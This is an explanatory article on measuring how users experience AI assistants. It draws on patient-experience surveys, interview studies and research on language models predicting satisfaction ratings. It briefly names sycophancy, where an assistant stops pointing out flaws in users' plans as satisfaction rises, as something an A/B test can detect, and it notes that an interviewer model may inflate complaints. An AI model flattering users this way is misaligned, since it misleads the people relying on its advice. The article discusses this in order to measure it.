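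A satisfaction survey might include the question "How satisfied were you with the doctor's explanations?" An experience survey might instead include "During this visit, how often did the doctor explain things in a way you could understand?", with answers from "never" to "always". Two patients with different expectations can both answer "always" if they understood everything. Expectations can still affect the answers, since people differ on what counts as a clear explanation, but they should matter less than in a satisfaction survey.

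AHRQ's *Principles Underlying CAHPS Surveys* requires every such question to specify a time frame or event, such as "in the past six months", and to name the clinician or organisation it concerns. Questions may cover only care that patients experienced or could observe, and only matters on which the patient is the best or only source. Susan Edgman-Levitan, who has worked on CAHPS from the beginning, says in AHRQ's *How CAHPS Surveys Measure Patient Experience* that the surveys therefore leave out the technical quality of treatment. For example, patients can report how promptly a medical question was answered, but someone else has to judge whether the answer was right.

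Survey designers usually keep an overall rating as well. The 31-item CAHPS questionnaire in *Does an “EZ” Survey Improve the Data Quality of the Consumer Assessment* has 12 questions about what happened and one rating of the provider from 0 to 10. Researchers can use both to see which events go with a low rating.

Many questions apply only to some patients. *Development and preliminary validation of a patient-report experience measure of acute oncology* presents a questionnaire in which patients first report which service they contacted. They then answer questions about particular events, such as whether help on the phone resolved the problem, with four options from "Yes, definitely" to "No, not at all". Without this routing, a patient who never phoned anyone would have to guess or skip the question.

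The Picker questionnaire turns each answer into a yes or a no. The original version had 40 questions, and researchers coded each answer as either a problem or no problem, a problem being something that could have gone better in the patient's eyes. Related questions form a group, such as "physical comfort" or "respect for patient preferences", and each group gets a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{problem score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{questions in the group on which the patient reported a problem}}{\text{questions in the group}}$$

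The problem rate depends heavily on which answers the researchers count as a problem. If a question offers "always", "sometimes" and "never", counting "sometimes" as a problem can easily double the rate. Two surveys can be compared only if they use the same coding.

### Satisfied patients who reported problems

*Patients' experiences and satisfaction with health care* (2002) compared the two kinds of question. Researchers mailed the 40 Picker questions, along with an overall rating from "poor" to "excellent", to 3,592 people who had recently left one of five Scottish hospitals. Of the 2,249 who replied, almost 90% were satisfied. But 55% of those who rated their care "excellent" reported at least four problems, and 13% reported ten or more.

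The "excellent" ratings did reflect what had happened, since patients with more problems were generally less satisfied (a correlation of about 0.65). Someone whose operation went well may also think, perhaps rightly, that four lapses in a week are minor. But the hospital can't learn about those lapses from a rating of "excellent". The Picker scores, together with age, sex and health, accounted for about half of the variation in satisfaction. The rest came from expectations, noise and events the questionnaire missed.

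Experience reports are most useful when read one question at a time. *Evaluating patient experiences in decentralised acute care using the Picker Patient Experience* used a later 15-question version with 479 patients, of whom only 14 reported no problems. About 9% said staff had not always treated them with respect and dignity, 45% had a problem with discussing their fears with a doctor, and 73% had a problem with information about danger signs to watch for at home. A ward manager can use these figures to decide what to work on first, but couldn't do that with an average satisfaction rating of 8.7.

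### Fifty patients watch their own consultations

Patients can still answer generously when a questionnaire asks about particular aspects of care. Burt, Newbould and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care*, compared patients' questionnaire answers with what they said later while watching a recording of the same visit. Several of the researchers had also worked on the interviews about wasting the doctor's time, which used the same method. They again chose English practices with low ratings for communication, because other practices would have had too few ratings below "very good".

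Straight after the consultation, patients rated the doctor on seven items, such as listening, explaining tests and treatments, and taking their problems seriously, using a five-point scale from "very good" to "very poor". The 50 patients who later gave interviews chose "very good" for 64% of the items and "good" for 29%. None chose "poor" or "very poor" for any item.

Up to four weeks later, an interviewer went through the recording with each patient and asked three questions about each item: how the doctor had done on that point in the consultation they had just watched, what the patient had been thinking about when answering, and why that answer had seemed right. The published comparison uses only the replies to the first question. The researchers extracted 230 statements from the transcripts, and two GPs who didn't know the patients' ratings classified each as positive, neutral or negative.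 When the GPs disagreed, they discussed the statement until they agreed on a label.

| What the patient had ticked | Positive statements | Neutral statements | Negative statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 132 (84.6%) | 16 (10.3%) | 8 (5.1%) | 156 |
| Good | 31 (41.9%) | 29 (39.2%) | 14 (18.9%) | 74 |

(The published table gives the first total as 151, but its counts add up to 156, and the percentages fit that figure.)

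Some of the negative statements contradict the patients' questionnaire answers. One patient had ticked "good" or "very good" for listening but told the interviewer, "No, he didn't listen to me." Another said the doctor "wasn't very caring". The two items on asking about symptoms and explaining tests and treatments drew more neutral and negative statements than the other five, even among patients who had given the same rating. Burt and colleagues suggest that patients may find these more clinical matters harder to judge.

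The study gives good evidence that "good" is clearly worse than "very good", but only a rough estimate of how often a "good" rating hides a complaint. All 22 negative statements came from just seven people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18.9% figure runs from 6.7% to 43.3%.

It's also unclear why the accounts differed. Burt and colleagues propose that some patients hold back criticism on a form and are freer in an interview, and that others struggle to judge care that was less than very good. But the interviews took place weeks later, when patients might have known whether the treatment had worked. Watching the recording may also have changed their minds, because a patient might notice for the first time that the doctor was typing while she described her pain. Interviewing a random half of the patients without the recording would have separated these explanations. The study also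 doesn't establish which account was more accurate, which would take expert scoring of the consultations.

Burt and colleagues warn against adding "good" and "very good" ratings together, because the total makes care look better than it was. That advice is still sound, and US hospital surveys already report "always" separately from "usually". Companies that count both 4s and 5s as satisfied users are combining ratings in the same way. A 4 without a label may not mean the same as "good", but a developer can find out by interviewing some of the people who gave it.

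#### A figure to be careful with

*Maximizing the Potential of Patient-Reported Assessments by Using the Open-Source Concerto Platform* (Harrison, Loe and colleagues, 2020) later greatly overstated this result. It reported that nearly 60% of respondents who rated their consultation "good" gave contradictory feedback when interviewed. The figure apparently comes from adding the neutral statements (39.2%) to the negative ones (18.9%), which makes 58.1%.

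There are two mistakes in this. First, the percentages count statements, not patients, and one patient could contribute up to seven. Second, a neutral statement doesn't contradict a "good" rating. For example, a patient might rate the doctor "good" at explaining a treatment and later say that the doctor told her what the tablets were for. Two-thirds of the supposedly contradictory statements were neutral in this way. The share of statements that did contradict a "good" rating was 18.9%.

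#### When the interviewer asks for complaints

Interviews can bring out far more criticism than this. For *Patient satisfaction with healthcare provided by family doctors*, Marcinowicz, Chlabicz and Grebowski (2009) interviewed 36 patients from nine Polish practices, some for more than two hours. Of 1,305 statements that praised or criticised the care, 47.2% were negative.

Part of the reason is that two of the six questions in the interview guide were about dissatisfaction. The patients were also talking about years of visits rather than one, and the researchers had no ratings from the same patients to compare with the interviews. So 47% isn't an estimate of how much criticism a questionnaire misses.

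A comparison within the interviews is more useful. When patients spoke in general terms, such as "Everything is always all right", 73.5% of their statements were positive. Statements about their dealings with the doctor were split almost evenly between positive and negative, and two-thirds of those about practical matters, such as waiting and reception staff, were negative. The interviewer and patients were the same throughout, so differences in politeness or in who took part don't explain the gap. People may speak generally when they are content and specifically when they aren't, but we would also expect this pattern if asking for an overall verdict hides particular faults.

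### Experience questions can also hit a ceiling

Questions about what happened can still produce ceiling effects. In *Validation of the PREM-MSZ resulting in the PREM-Q8*, 31,120 Dutch outpatients answered six questions, such as whether the provider had listened carefully and whether staff had worked well together, on a scale from 1 ("No, not at all") to 10 ("Yes, completely"). On every question, between 47.0% and 55.5% gave a 10.

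The researchers point out that the ceiling effect disappeared among "detractors", the patients who gave 6 or less when asked if they would recommend the clinic. On each question, only 9.7–13.6% of them gave a 10. This is only weakly reassuring, because people who wouldn't recommend a clinic are unlikely to give it top marks for listening.

The researchers also sampled equal numbers of promoters, detractors and people in between, and the share of 10s fell to 31–38% even though the questions were the same. Top scores in an assistant's survey could also fall if more dissatisfied users respond, so fewer top scores don't prove that a questionnaire is better.

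The ten-point scale may be partly to blame. Whether the doctor explained the disadvantages of an operation is close to a matter of fact, but a patient who answers "8 out of 10" is grading the explanation. The question about advantages and disadvantages had the lowest share of 10s (47.0%), while the question about confidence in the provider's expertise, which least resembles a question about an event, had the highest (55.5%). The gap is small and the questions differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

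Patients' preference for this scale, despite its ceiling effect, is weak evidence. In test interviews, the first three participants had trouble choosing between 8, 9 and 10, so the researchers showed later participants an alternative on which 6 meant "yes" and higher numbers meant stronger agreement. At most five women compared the two scales, and nobody measured whether the alternative would have reduced the ceiling effect. Several participants wanted a different kind of scale, such as one from 1 to 5 or one labelled "never", "sometimes", "often" and "always".

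Labels of that kind don't prevent a ceiling either. In the study of 479 acute patients, 91% reported no problem with respect and dignity. But a ceiling is more informative when the question is about an event. If 91% of users say that the assistant answered every question they asked, the developer knows that the other 9% had a question go unanswered. With five-star ratings from 91% of users, the developer doesn't know what the rest disliked, or whether those who gave five stars had anything to dislike. Once nearly everyone reports that something went right, the developer can also replace the question with one about something that goes wrong more often.

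### Six questions for an assistant

A questionnaire for an assistant that follows the CAHPS principles could open with a line such as "These questions are about the conversation you have just had with Claude", followed by:

| | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the assistant leave any of your questions unanswered? | No / Yes, one / Yes, more than one |
| 2 | Did you have to repeat an instruction because the assistant hadn't followed it? | No / Once / More than once / I gave no instructions |
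| 3 | Did the assistant misunderstand what you wanted? | No / Yes, but we cleared it up / Yes, and it never got there |
| 4 | Did the assistant tell you that it was unsure about something? | Yes, and I could tell what / Yes, but I couldn't tell what / No / I don't remember |
| 5 | Did the assistant point out a problem with your idea or plan? | Yes / No / I didn't describe one |
| 6 | Was there any part of the answer that you couldn't follow? | No / A small part / A large part |

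Questions 1, 2, 3 and 6 can use Picker-style coding, since it is nearly always bad if an assistant skips a question or loses the reader, but questions 4 and 5 can't. If the founder's plan for a lunch-delivery business had been sound, "No" would have been the right answer to question 5, yet Picker-style coding would give a perfect score on that question to an assistant that invents weaknesses in every plan.

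These two questions are still valuable in an A/B test, where both versions get the same mix of plans. Suppose 40% of users with a plan say that the old version pointed out a problem, and only 25% say so of the new one. Unless the developer wanted fewer objections, the drop is a warning of sycophancy, and satisfaction could rise at the same time. By the formula used earlier for top-box shares, about 150 answers per version are enough to detect a drop of that size. Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall in unanswered questions from 20% to 15% of conversations, takes about 900 per version. Experience reports are easier to interpret than ratings, but they don't necessarily require fewer respondents.

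Adding the six answers into a single score would be a mistake, because an assistant can follow instructions perfectly and still never admit that it's unsure. For this reason, the PREM-Q8 researchers didn't calculate a total or use the item response models described earlier, which treat every question as a measure of the same underlying thing. A developer also can't estimate one answer from the others. Showing each user one question at random still gives a rate for every event, but it takes six times as many users to collect the same number of answers to each question.

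#### What a user can and can't see

The rule against asking patients about technical quality matters even more for AI assistants, because users often ask about things they don't already know.

| The user can usually say | The user usually can't say |
|---|---|
| Whether a question went unanswered | Whether the answer was true |
| Whether the assistant said it was unsure | Whether it ought to have been unsure |
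| Whether it gave a source | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Whether she noticed a warning | Whether an important warning was missing |

When a developer asks "Was the answer accurate?", a "yes" from someone who doesn't know the subject means only that they believed the answer. Sharma and colleagues found a high thumbs-up rate among users who seemed to have adopted a false belief. Programmers are a partial exception, since they can often run the code and see whether it works. A better question is "Did you check any of this answer somewhere else, and what did you find?", because it is about something the user did.

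Unlike hospital stays, conversations with assistants also leave a complete record. Developers can check the text to see whether the assistant cited a source, so they don't need to ask the user. If they follow the principle that the respondent should be the best or only source of the information, they should ask mainly about what they can't learn from the text, such as whether the assistant understood what the user meant, whether the user could follow the answer, and whether the user noticed any warning.

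A user's answer to the last of these can usefully differ from the transcript. The founder in the earlier example never reached the line about cash flow, so she would answer "No" to question 5, although the warning is in the transcript. Both records are accurate, and the developer learns from comparing them that the warning has to come earlier.

### Testing the questions before using them

Users may not understand a question as its writer intended. Survey researchers check this with *cognitive interviews*, in which a few people answer the draft questionnaire and explain how they arrived at each answer. CAHPS developers hold such interviews in English and Spanish, along with focus groups and field tests, according to *Stakeholder input on the CAHPS ambulatory surveys*.

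There are two ways to run these interviews, and the PREM-Q8 researchers used both. The participant can think aloud while answering, without guidance from the interviewer, or the interviewer can ask questions such as "How did you come up with your answer?" and "Why didn't you score higher or lower?" In eight interviews, the researchers found 17 problems, seven of which concerned the answer options. Some patients couldn't see most of the cooperation between staff that they were asked to rate, so they based their answers on what they had seen. One hadn't thought about her trust in the provider's expertise at the time and answered from general assumptions.

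Murphy, Hollinghurst and Salisbury (2018), in *Qualitative assessment of the primary care outcomes questionnaire*, interviewed 20 patients in three rounds and looked for problems with a version of Tourangeau's model of how people answer questions. In its usual form, the model has four steps: a person understands the question, recalls what happened, forms a judgement and picks an option. Each step can go wrong in its own way, as question 4 in the table above shows:

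- **Understanding.** A user may take the standing notice under the text box, which says that the assistant can make mistakes, as the assistant telling her it was unsure.
- **Recall.** After 40 exchanges about a tax return, she may remember only the last few.
- **Judgement.** She has to decide whether "this will probably work" counts as being unsure.
- **Choosing an option.** If the assistant was clear about one doubt and vague about another, neither "yes" answer fits.

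The interviewer can then open the transcript and look for the passage with the participant. If the assistant had written "I'm not certain this applies in Scotland" and she answered "No", a follow-up question will show whether she missed the sentence or didn't think it counted. If she missed it, the original question is worded fine and the problem is with the assistant. If she didn't think it counted, the original question needs an example.

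The number of interviews needed depends on how rare a problem researchers want to find. If a share $p$ of users would misread a question, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants misreads it is $1-(1-p)^n$. Eight interviews have an 83% chance of catching a misreading that affects one user in five, but only a 34% chance if it affects one in twenty. Twenty interviews raise the chance of catching the rarer misreading to 64%. Researchers often stop when new interviews turn up nothing new, but this can happen well before they have found the rarer problems.

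Who takes part matters as much. The PREM-Q8 researchers tried to recruit about 25 men but interviewed none of them. A developer who tests questions on colleagues has a worse sample, because people who work on assistants know what "unsure" is supposed to mean.

### Going through the transcript with the user

The English study is a good model for finding out what an assistant's users mean by their ratings, and it is easier to copy with text than with film. It could work like this:

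1. At the end of a conversation, a random sample of users give an overall rating and answer the six questions. The developer asks whether they would be willing to discuss the conversation later.
2. The developer invites some people from each level of rating, with extra invitations for those who gave a 4. In the English study, the second-best rating was the one that said least about the patient's experience.
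3. Within a few days, an interviewer and the user read through the transcript together. The user can first remove anything private.
4. For each question, the interviewer adapts the English prompts: "How was *pointing out problems* in the conversation we've just read?", then "What were you thinking about when you answered that question?" and "What made you decide this was the right response?"
5. Two people who haven't seen the ratings classify the user's statements as positive, neutral or negative, each working alone before they compare.
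6. The developer reports how many *people* made a negative statement as well as how many statements were negative, and calculates margins of error that allow for several statements coming from one person.

A few changes would fix weaknesses in the original. A random half of the users could describe the conversation from memory before seeing the transcript, which would show how much rereading changes their view. Interviewing users soon after the conversation would leave less time for later events to affect their accounts. If the developer knows the assistant made a factual error, the interviewer should mention it only at the end, since otherwise the interview measures how people feel about having been misled. The interviewer also shouldn't introduce herself as one of the assistant's developers.

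A transcript doesn't show whether the user read every word or skimmed, whereas a film of a medical consultation shows the patient's face when the doctor interrupts her. To find out, the interviewer can ask the user to point to the parts she remembers reading.

The main limit of interviews is sample size. The English interviews had a median length of 53 minutes, so 50 of them took about 44 hours, not counting transcription and classification. Seven of the 50 patients had something negative to say, which means the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. That range is too wide for comparing two versions of an assistant. Interviews are worth the time for finding faults, where one well-explained complaint can be enough, and for learning what a rating of 4 means before a company sets a target based on it.

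### Having an AI conduct the interview

If the interviewer's time is the main constraint, a program can ask the questions instead. Harrison and colleagues describe a simple tool of this kind for surgical patients, which predates today's assistants. The patient picks one of 12 emotions to describe how she feels about her care, writes why, and then says which part of the visit caused the feeling. The questions are the same for everyone, and software analyses the text. This gives more detail than a rating because patients who pick a bad feeling also say where it came from.

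A language model can also base each question on the user's last answer. When a user says that the advice was "fine, mostly", the model can prompt her to explain "mostly" and display the passage she is talking about. This makes the transcript interview described above possible with thousands of people instead of 50.

More interviews would narrow the margins of error but, as with ratings, they wouldn't correct for who agrees to take part. A developer should therefore publish how many people it invited, how many started and how many finished, as the PREM-Q8 researchers did when they reported that 31,120 of 99,539 invited patients completed their questionnaire. People who quit an automated interview halfway are a particular worry because they may have the least patience for assistants.

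Politeness may also bias these interviews. The experiments by Nass and colleagues suggest that people are kinder to a computer that asks about itself. If so, an assistant shouldn't interview users about its own answers, at least not under its own name and in its own voice. An interviewer model that tends to agree with users may instead exaggerate their complaints, repeating a mild grumble as a serious complaint that the user then goes along with. Researchers can catch this only by reading a sample of full interviews rather than the model's summaries.

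A developer can measure these effects by randomly assigning willing users to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a written form, all with the same opening questions. The developer can then compare the share of invited users who report a specific problem that a reader can find in the transcript. Vague complaints don't count towards this share, and a method that puts people off scores lower. If a human and an AI interviewer both drew a complaint from 14% of the people they interviewed, the developer would need about 200 interviews with each to show that the rates differ by no more than ten percentage points. At the pace of the English study, the human interviews would take about 180 hours.

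## Inferring experience from conversations and behaviour

Surveys, comparisons and interviews depend on users agreeing to answer, and most don't. But every conversation leaves a transcript and a record of what the user did next. If a developer could infer satisfaction from these records, it would have a score for every conversation instead of the 2% or so that users rate. The inferred scores would still have to be checked against what users report, which has all the faults described so far.

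### Success minus costs

The classic method is PARADISE, which Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed for spoken systems such as telephone timetable services. It assumes that users are satisfied when they get what they wanted without much trouble:

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of turns, the time taken or the number of misunderstandings. $N$ converts each measure to standard deviations from its average, so that minutes and errors can be added. To find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$, the developer has some users rate their satisfaction and fits a regression to predict the ratings. The formula can then score new dialogues without more user ratings.

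Task success is the share of details that the system and the user got right, corrected for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the actual share and $P(E)$ is the share expected by chance. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for two train-timetable systems. System A confirms each detail separately and gets 79.5% of them right. System B saves time by treating what it recognised as correct unless the caller objects, and gets 59% right. With 7.9% expected by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. But the example dialogue with A takes 23 utterances, while the one with B takes 10.

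With only two systems, each is exactly one standard deviation from the average on both measures. If the regression gives success a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and B scores −0.2. If the weights are swapped, A scores −0.2 and B scores 0.2.

The weights also depend on the task. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) found that when people used voice assistants, completing the task mattered a lot to their satisfaction with making a phone call, while effort was key for planning a night out. A formula fitted to one kind of request may therefore rank versions of an assistant wrongly on another. They also found that satisfaction with a whole task can't be reduced to satisfaction with its separate requests.

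Satisfaction is much harder to predict than task success. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model that predicted task success correctly 94.7% of the time but satisfaction only 34.4% of the time.

### Users who were satisfied with wrong answers

*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) applied PARADISE to GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. Programmers used the assistant to check whether a medical-records program met requirements taken from HIPAA, a US law that covers health privacy. For each requirement, the assistant had to judge whether the program met it, explain why and point to the relevant code. Two experts had already agreed on the correct answers.

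| Part of the answer | Match with the experts (0 to 1) | Users' average agreement (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program met the requirement | 0.381 | 3.27 |
| Explanation | 0.520 | 3.31 |
| Location in the code | 0.203 | 3.34 |

Users agreed with 91–94% of the answers. For example, one participant strongly agreed with an answer about a requirement for creating passwords, even though the assistant had cited a file that resets passwords.

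The accuracy figure for explanations measures how close they are in meaning to the experts' explanations, not the share that were right. The other figures are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what the assistant gave was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it found). An F1 score normally can't exceed the average of the two. For code location, precision and recall were 0.151 and 0.142, so the F1 score of 0.203 is either a mistake or covers different cases. Accuracy on code location was poor either way, but users gave this part the highest rating.

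To find out what did predict satisfaction, the researchers started with 21 possible predictors and repeatedly removed the least significant one until three were left:

$$N(\text{satisfaction}) = -0.583\,N(\text{words per response}) - 0.485\,N(\text{given data}) + 0.422\,N(\text{proactive turns})$$

Task success was the last predictor to drop out of the regression, and Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that the system's correctness did not predict satisfaction. That conclusion is too strong for a regression on 32 dialogues, which would probably miss any simple correlation weaker than about 0.35. The task-success measure is also puzzling, because its values go up to 1.80 and $\kappa$ can't exceed 1.

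The evidence for the three surviving predictors is also weak. The researchers interpret the second one as a sign that users dislike being given too much information. But the number of "given data" turns correlated almost perfectly with the total number of turns (0.98), so the result may only mean that users were less satisfied after long conversations. Of the 36 proactive turns, 12 came from a single dialogue. With so many candidates and so few dialogues, some predictors could easily have survived by chance.

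The finding that users gave inaccurate answers high ratings is much better supported than the formula. It also shows a problem with fitting any formula to satisfaction ratings, because if users can't see the errors, even a perfect prediction of their ratings won't reflect those errors.

### Asking a language model to read the transcript

Instead of choosing predictors by hand, developers can now give a language model the transcript and a rating scale, and ask it which score the user would have given. They can also ask for the evidence behind the score and let the model decline if there is too little. Complaints such as "no, that's still wrong" provide plenty of evidence, but users who left contented with a polished but false answer would look the same as users who were well served.

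*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 378 coding conversations from two public collections. A DeepSeek model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The scores averaged 3.99 for database questions and 2.69 for debugging a configuration, and they fell as conversations got longer and turned into rounds of bug-fixing.

Manual reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases, but they weren't the users. They inferred satisfaction from the same transcripts, using the quality of each answer and clues such as "don't", "not" or thanks in the user's next message. The agreement therefore shows that the model's judgments are similar to those of outsiders, who could make the same mistakes. The model's scoring criteria also came from a benchmark for answer quality, which isn't the same as satisfaction.

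Zhang and colleagues then had students give each of 112 conversations an overall score, paying extra attention to how it ended. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to score them higher than the students did. The researchers acknowledge that their approach can miss signs such as a user abandoning the conversation.

Comparisons with real users' ratings have been less encouraging. In a large study of ChatGPT use, text classifiers agreed only marginally with users' own satisfaction ratings (Chatterji et al., 2025, cited in Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025, *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*).

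### Guessing baseball fans' ratings from their comments

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) reports the most detailed test against people's own ratings, using 9,961 surveys from people who had attended games of five Major League Baseball teams in spring 2025. Each fan rated the experience from 0 to 10 and was then asked to explain the rating in writing. A language model predicted the rating from the written explanation alone.

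With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 came within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time. This rose to 69% with a revised prompt that told the model to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh the good against the bad, and not to deduct too much for a minor complaint in an otherwise positive comment. The newer GPT-5.2 got 67% with the revised prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 61%.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because most of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10. A program that ignored the comments and always guessed 9 would have been within one point 65% of the time. The paper compares the model's rate of exact matches, 39%, with the 9% expected from random guessing, but always guessing 10 would have been exactly right 32% of the time.

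The model did get some information about the ratings from the comments, though. Its average error was 1.22 points, compared with 1.96 for always guessing 9, and its guesses had a correlation of about 0.82 with the ratings, while a constant guess can't distinguish between fans. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found the scores consistent: for 87% of comments, the score was identical across three runs of the simple prompt.

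The wording of the comment made far more difference than the prompt or the model. The researchers sorted comments by whether they contained words from a list of positive and negative terms:

| Listed words in the comment | Comments | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 86% | 0.69 |
| Both | 767 | 68% | 1.20 |
| Neither | 4,189 | 58% | 1.58 |
| Negative only | 801 | 44% | 2.06 |

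These are the results for the revised prompt with GPT-4.1. Across the three better combinations of prompt and model, accuracy was 83–86% on purely positive comments and 42–44% on purely negative ones. Part of this gap may arise because fans who wrote only positive things probably gave mostly 9s and 10s, which are easy to guess within one point, while complaints can accompany any rating from 0 to 10.

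When the model missed by two points or more, its prediction was too low 86% of the time. One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team won, but that an encounter with a vendor had been very unpleasant. The fan gave an 8, and the model predicted 4. Another fan complained sarcastically about the long food lines but gave a 10, and the model predicted 3.

#### Do comments and ratings measure different things?

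Hong, Potteiger and Zapata argue that most of this gap is not an error. In their account, fans rate the whole day but comment on whatever stood out, which is often a queue or a parking charge. A fan can forgive the queue without saying so, and no better prompt or model can recover information that the comment doesn't contain.

The survey design supports this, because fans wrote their comments to explain their rating immediately after choosing it, so they had little time to forget anything or change their minds. The direction of the errors and the topics of the comments also fit. Guesses were off by more than one point for 39% of comments that mentioned lines or waiting, compared with 29% of the rest.

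The researchers also discuss other explanations, and admit that their data can't fully separate them:

- **The model may be too negative.** It has probably read many online reviews in which complaints go with low scores, so it may deduct more for a complaint than a fan would. The revised prompt was meant to counter this, and the small improvement suggests that the problem is real.
- **The ratings may be too high.** Fans may be generous with the number because it seems polite, or because they chose to attend, and franker in the comment.
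- **The model may avoid the ends of the scale.** Language models asked for a number tend to cluster on a few favourites.

The third explanation, that the model avoids extreme scores, can't account for the whole pattern. If that were the only problem, the model would underrate the happiest fans most and overrate those below the middle. In the earlier paper, the model's guesses were on average 0.76 points too low for fans who gave a 9 or 10, 1.64 too low for those who gave a 7 or 8, and 1.23 too low for those who gave between 3 and 6. They were too high only for fans who gave 0 to 2.

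Generous ratings are harder to rule out, because generosity may raise some ratings more than others. The researchers argue that it would raise all ratings evenly, which isn't what they see. But a fan with nothing to complain about has no reason to inflate her 10, while one who would honestly give a 5 may give a 7 and then write about the queue, which would make her comment look too negative for her rating.

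Having people guess the ratings from the same comments would help explain why the model's predictions are too low. If people also guessed too low, either the comments lack the necessary information or the ratings are inflated. If they guessed well, the error would come from the model.

The claim that no engineering can close the gap also goes beyond the evidence, which comes from two prompts and three models. Some of the error is predictable and easy to correct. When the simple prompt produced a guess between 4 and 8, fans' actual ratings averaged 0.7 to 2.2 points higher, so a developer could adjust each guess by the average difference.

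All three researchers work for Dimension Labs and ran the study on the company's own text-analysis platform. They recommend that companies use predicted ratings alongside surveys and pay special attention to customers for whom the two disagree. Dimension Labs benefits if its clients treat this disagreement as extra information instead of error. That doesn't make the interpretation wrong, and the researchers published their prompts and reported how little their improvements achieved. But an independent replication would be more useful than a third paper from the same company.

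Predicted ratings can still help to find faults. The best version identified 94% of the fans who reported a poor experience, though 43% of those it flagged hadn't reported one. Many of the fans it flagged wrongly had a specific complaint, which an engineer may want to know about regardless of the rating.

An assistant's transcripts are probably harder to interpret than these comments. The fans were explaining a rating, whereas a user who asks for a bug fix may never say how she feels about it.

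### Conversations with a robot

In another study, the models made the opposite error. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish conversations between 25 older adults and a talking robot. Five language models read the translated transcripts from the robot's point of view and rated how the person had felt, on scales from 1 to 5.

| | People's own average | Range of the five models' averages |
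|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.29 | 3.56–4.06 |
| Interest | 3.20 | 3.38–4.36 |
| Comfort | 3.00 | 3.60–4.14 |
| Enjoyment | 4.00 | 3.32–4.00 |

The models overestimated satisfaction, interest and comfort, but rated enjoyment at or below its real level. Their ratings were again very consistent when they repeated the task, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

The simplest explanation for why models underrated baseball fans' experience and overrated that of older adults talking to a robot may be that they give a moderately positive score to most ordinary text. That would be too low for a popular service and too high for a mediocre one. The model's guesses in the baseball study averaged about 67% of the way up the scale, and the models' satisfaction scores in the robot study were between 64% and 77% of the way up. People's own ratings differed much more, at 77% for the fans and 57%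 for the older adults. The texts also differed, since the fans were listing reasons for a score and the older adults were making conversation, perhaps politely. Two studies with different models can't establish the explanation, but a developer shouldn't assume that the error has the same direction everywhere.

The more comfortable people felt, the lower the comfort scores all five models tended to give them, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.67. Lockwood and colleagues think the scores reflected engagement rather than comfort. Someone can be fascinated by a robot and still find it strange to talk to, but a transcript shows only the fascination. In a pilot with a different robot, four lab members rated the strangeness at 3.5 on average, while the robot's model rated it at 1.25.

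A scoring error could produce the same negative correlations. The researchers calculated comfort by reversing people's answers to a question about strangeness, and if the answers were reversed once too often or not at all, good predictions would look like bad ones. The study's further test on invented conversations does little to rule this out. The models rated the hostile conversations as the strangest and the happy ones as the least strange. The researchers count this as the same failure, but most people would probably agree with the models.

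### Using a few real ratings to correct many predictions

Because the errors differ between services, a developer needs some ratings from its own users. Suppose a model scores 100,000 conversations and 500 randomly chosen users also give ratings. The developer can compare those users' ratings with the model's scores, then use the relationship to estimate the average rating for all 100,000 conversations.

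The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between scores and ratings. With the model, the 500 ratings are as informative about the average as roughly $500/(1-r^2)$ ratings would be without it. With the baseball correlation of 0.82, that is about 1,500 ratings. With 0.65, the best correlation for satisfaction in the robot study, it is about 870, and with 0.3 it is only 550.

This works only if the users who rate are typical of the rest, so it doesn't remove the bias from who chooses to answer. A developer can look for signs of that bias by comparing the model's scores for rated and unrated conversations. If the unrated conversations score much lower, the users who didn't rate them are probably less satisfied. Matching scores don't rule this out, because those users may be unhappy in ways the transcript doesn't show.

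### What users do next

Developers also count actions. These counts cover everyone and cost almost nothing, but every common signal can have a good or a bad cause:

| What the user does | A good reason | A bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases her request | The first answer helped her see what she really wanted | The assistant misunderstood her |
| Leaves without replying | She has what she needs | She has given up |
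| Copies the answer | She is going to use it | She wants another assistant to fix it |
| Comes back the next day | The assistant was useful | Yesterday's answer didn't work |

Rephrasing is the easiest to interpret, because the developer can compare the two requests. If the second asks for the same thing in different words, the first answer probably missed the point. If it adds a new condition, the user may just be making progress. In the coding conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that some users kept going back to the same starting point to try something else. About 30% of those conversations ended with two poorly scored answers in a row.

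Abandonment is harder to interpret, because users leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. Someone who asks how many grams are in a cup of flour should leave after one answer, and a developer that counted this as a failure would reward an assistant for prolonging conversations. Someone who leaves a half-finished tax return after correcting the same mistake three times has probably given up. The last few messages usually help distinguish these cases, but not when a user receives one long answer, sees that it is useless and closes the window.

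Copying shows that the user wanted the text somewhere else, but not what she did with it there. A coding tool can check whether the copied lines are still in the program a week later, but they may remain only because nobody has noticed a bug in them. The copying rate also depends on the interface, and moving the copy button could change it more than improving the model would.

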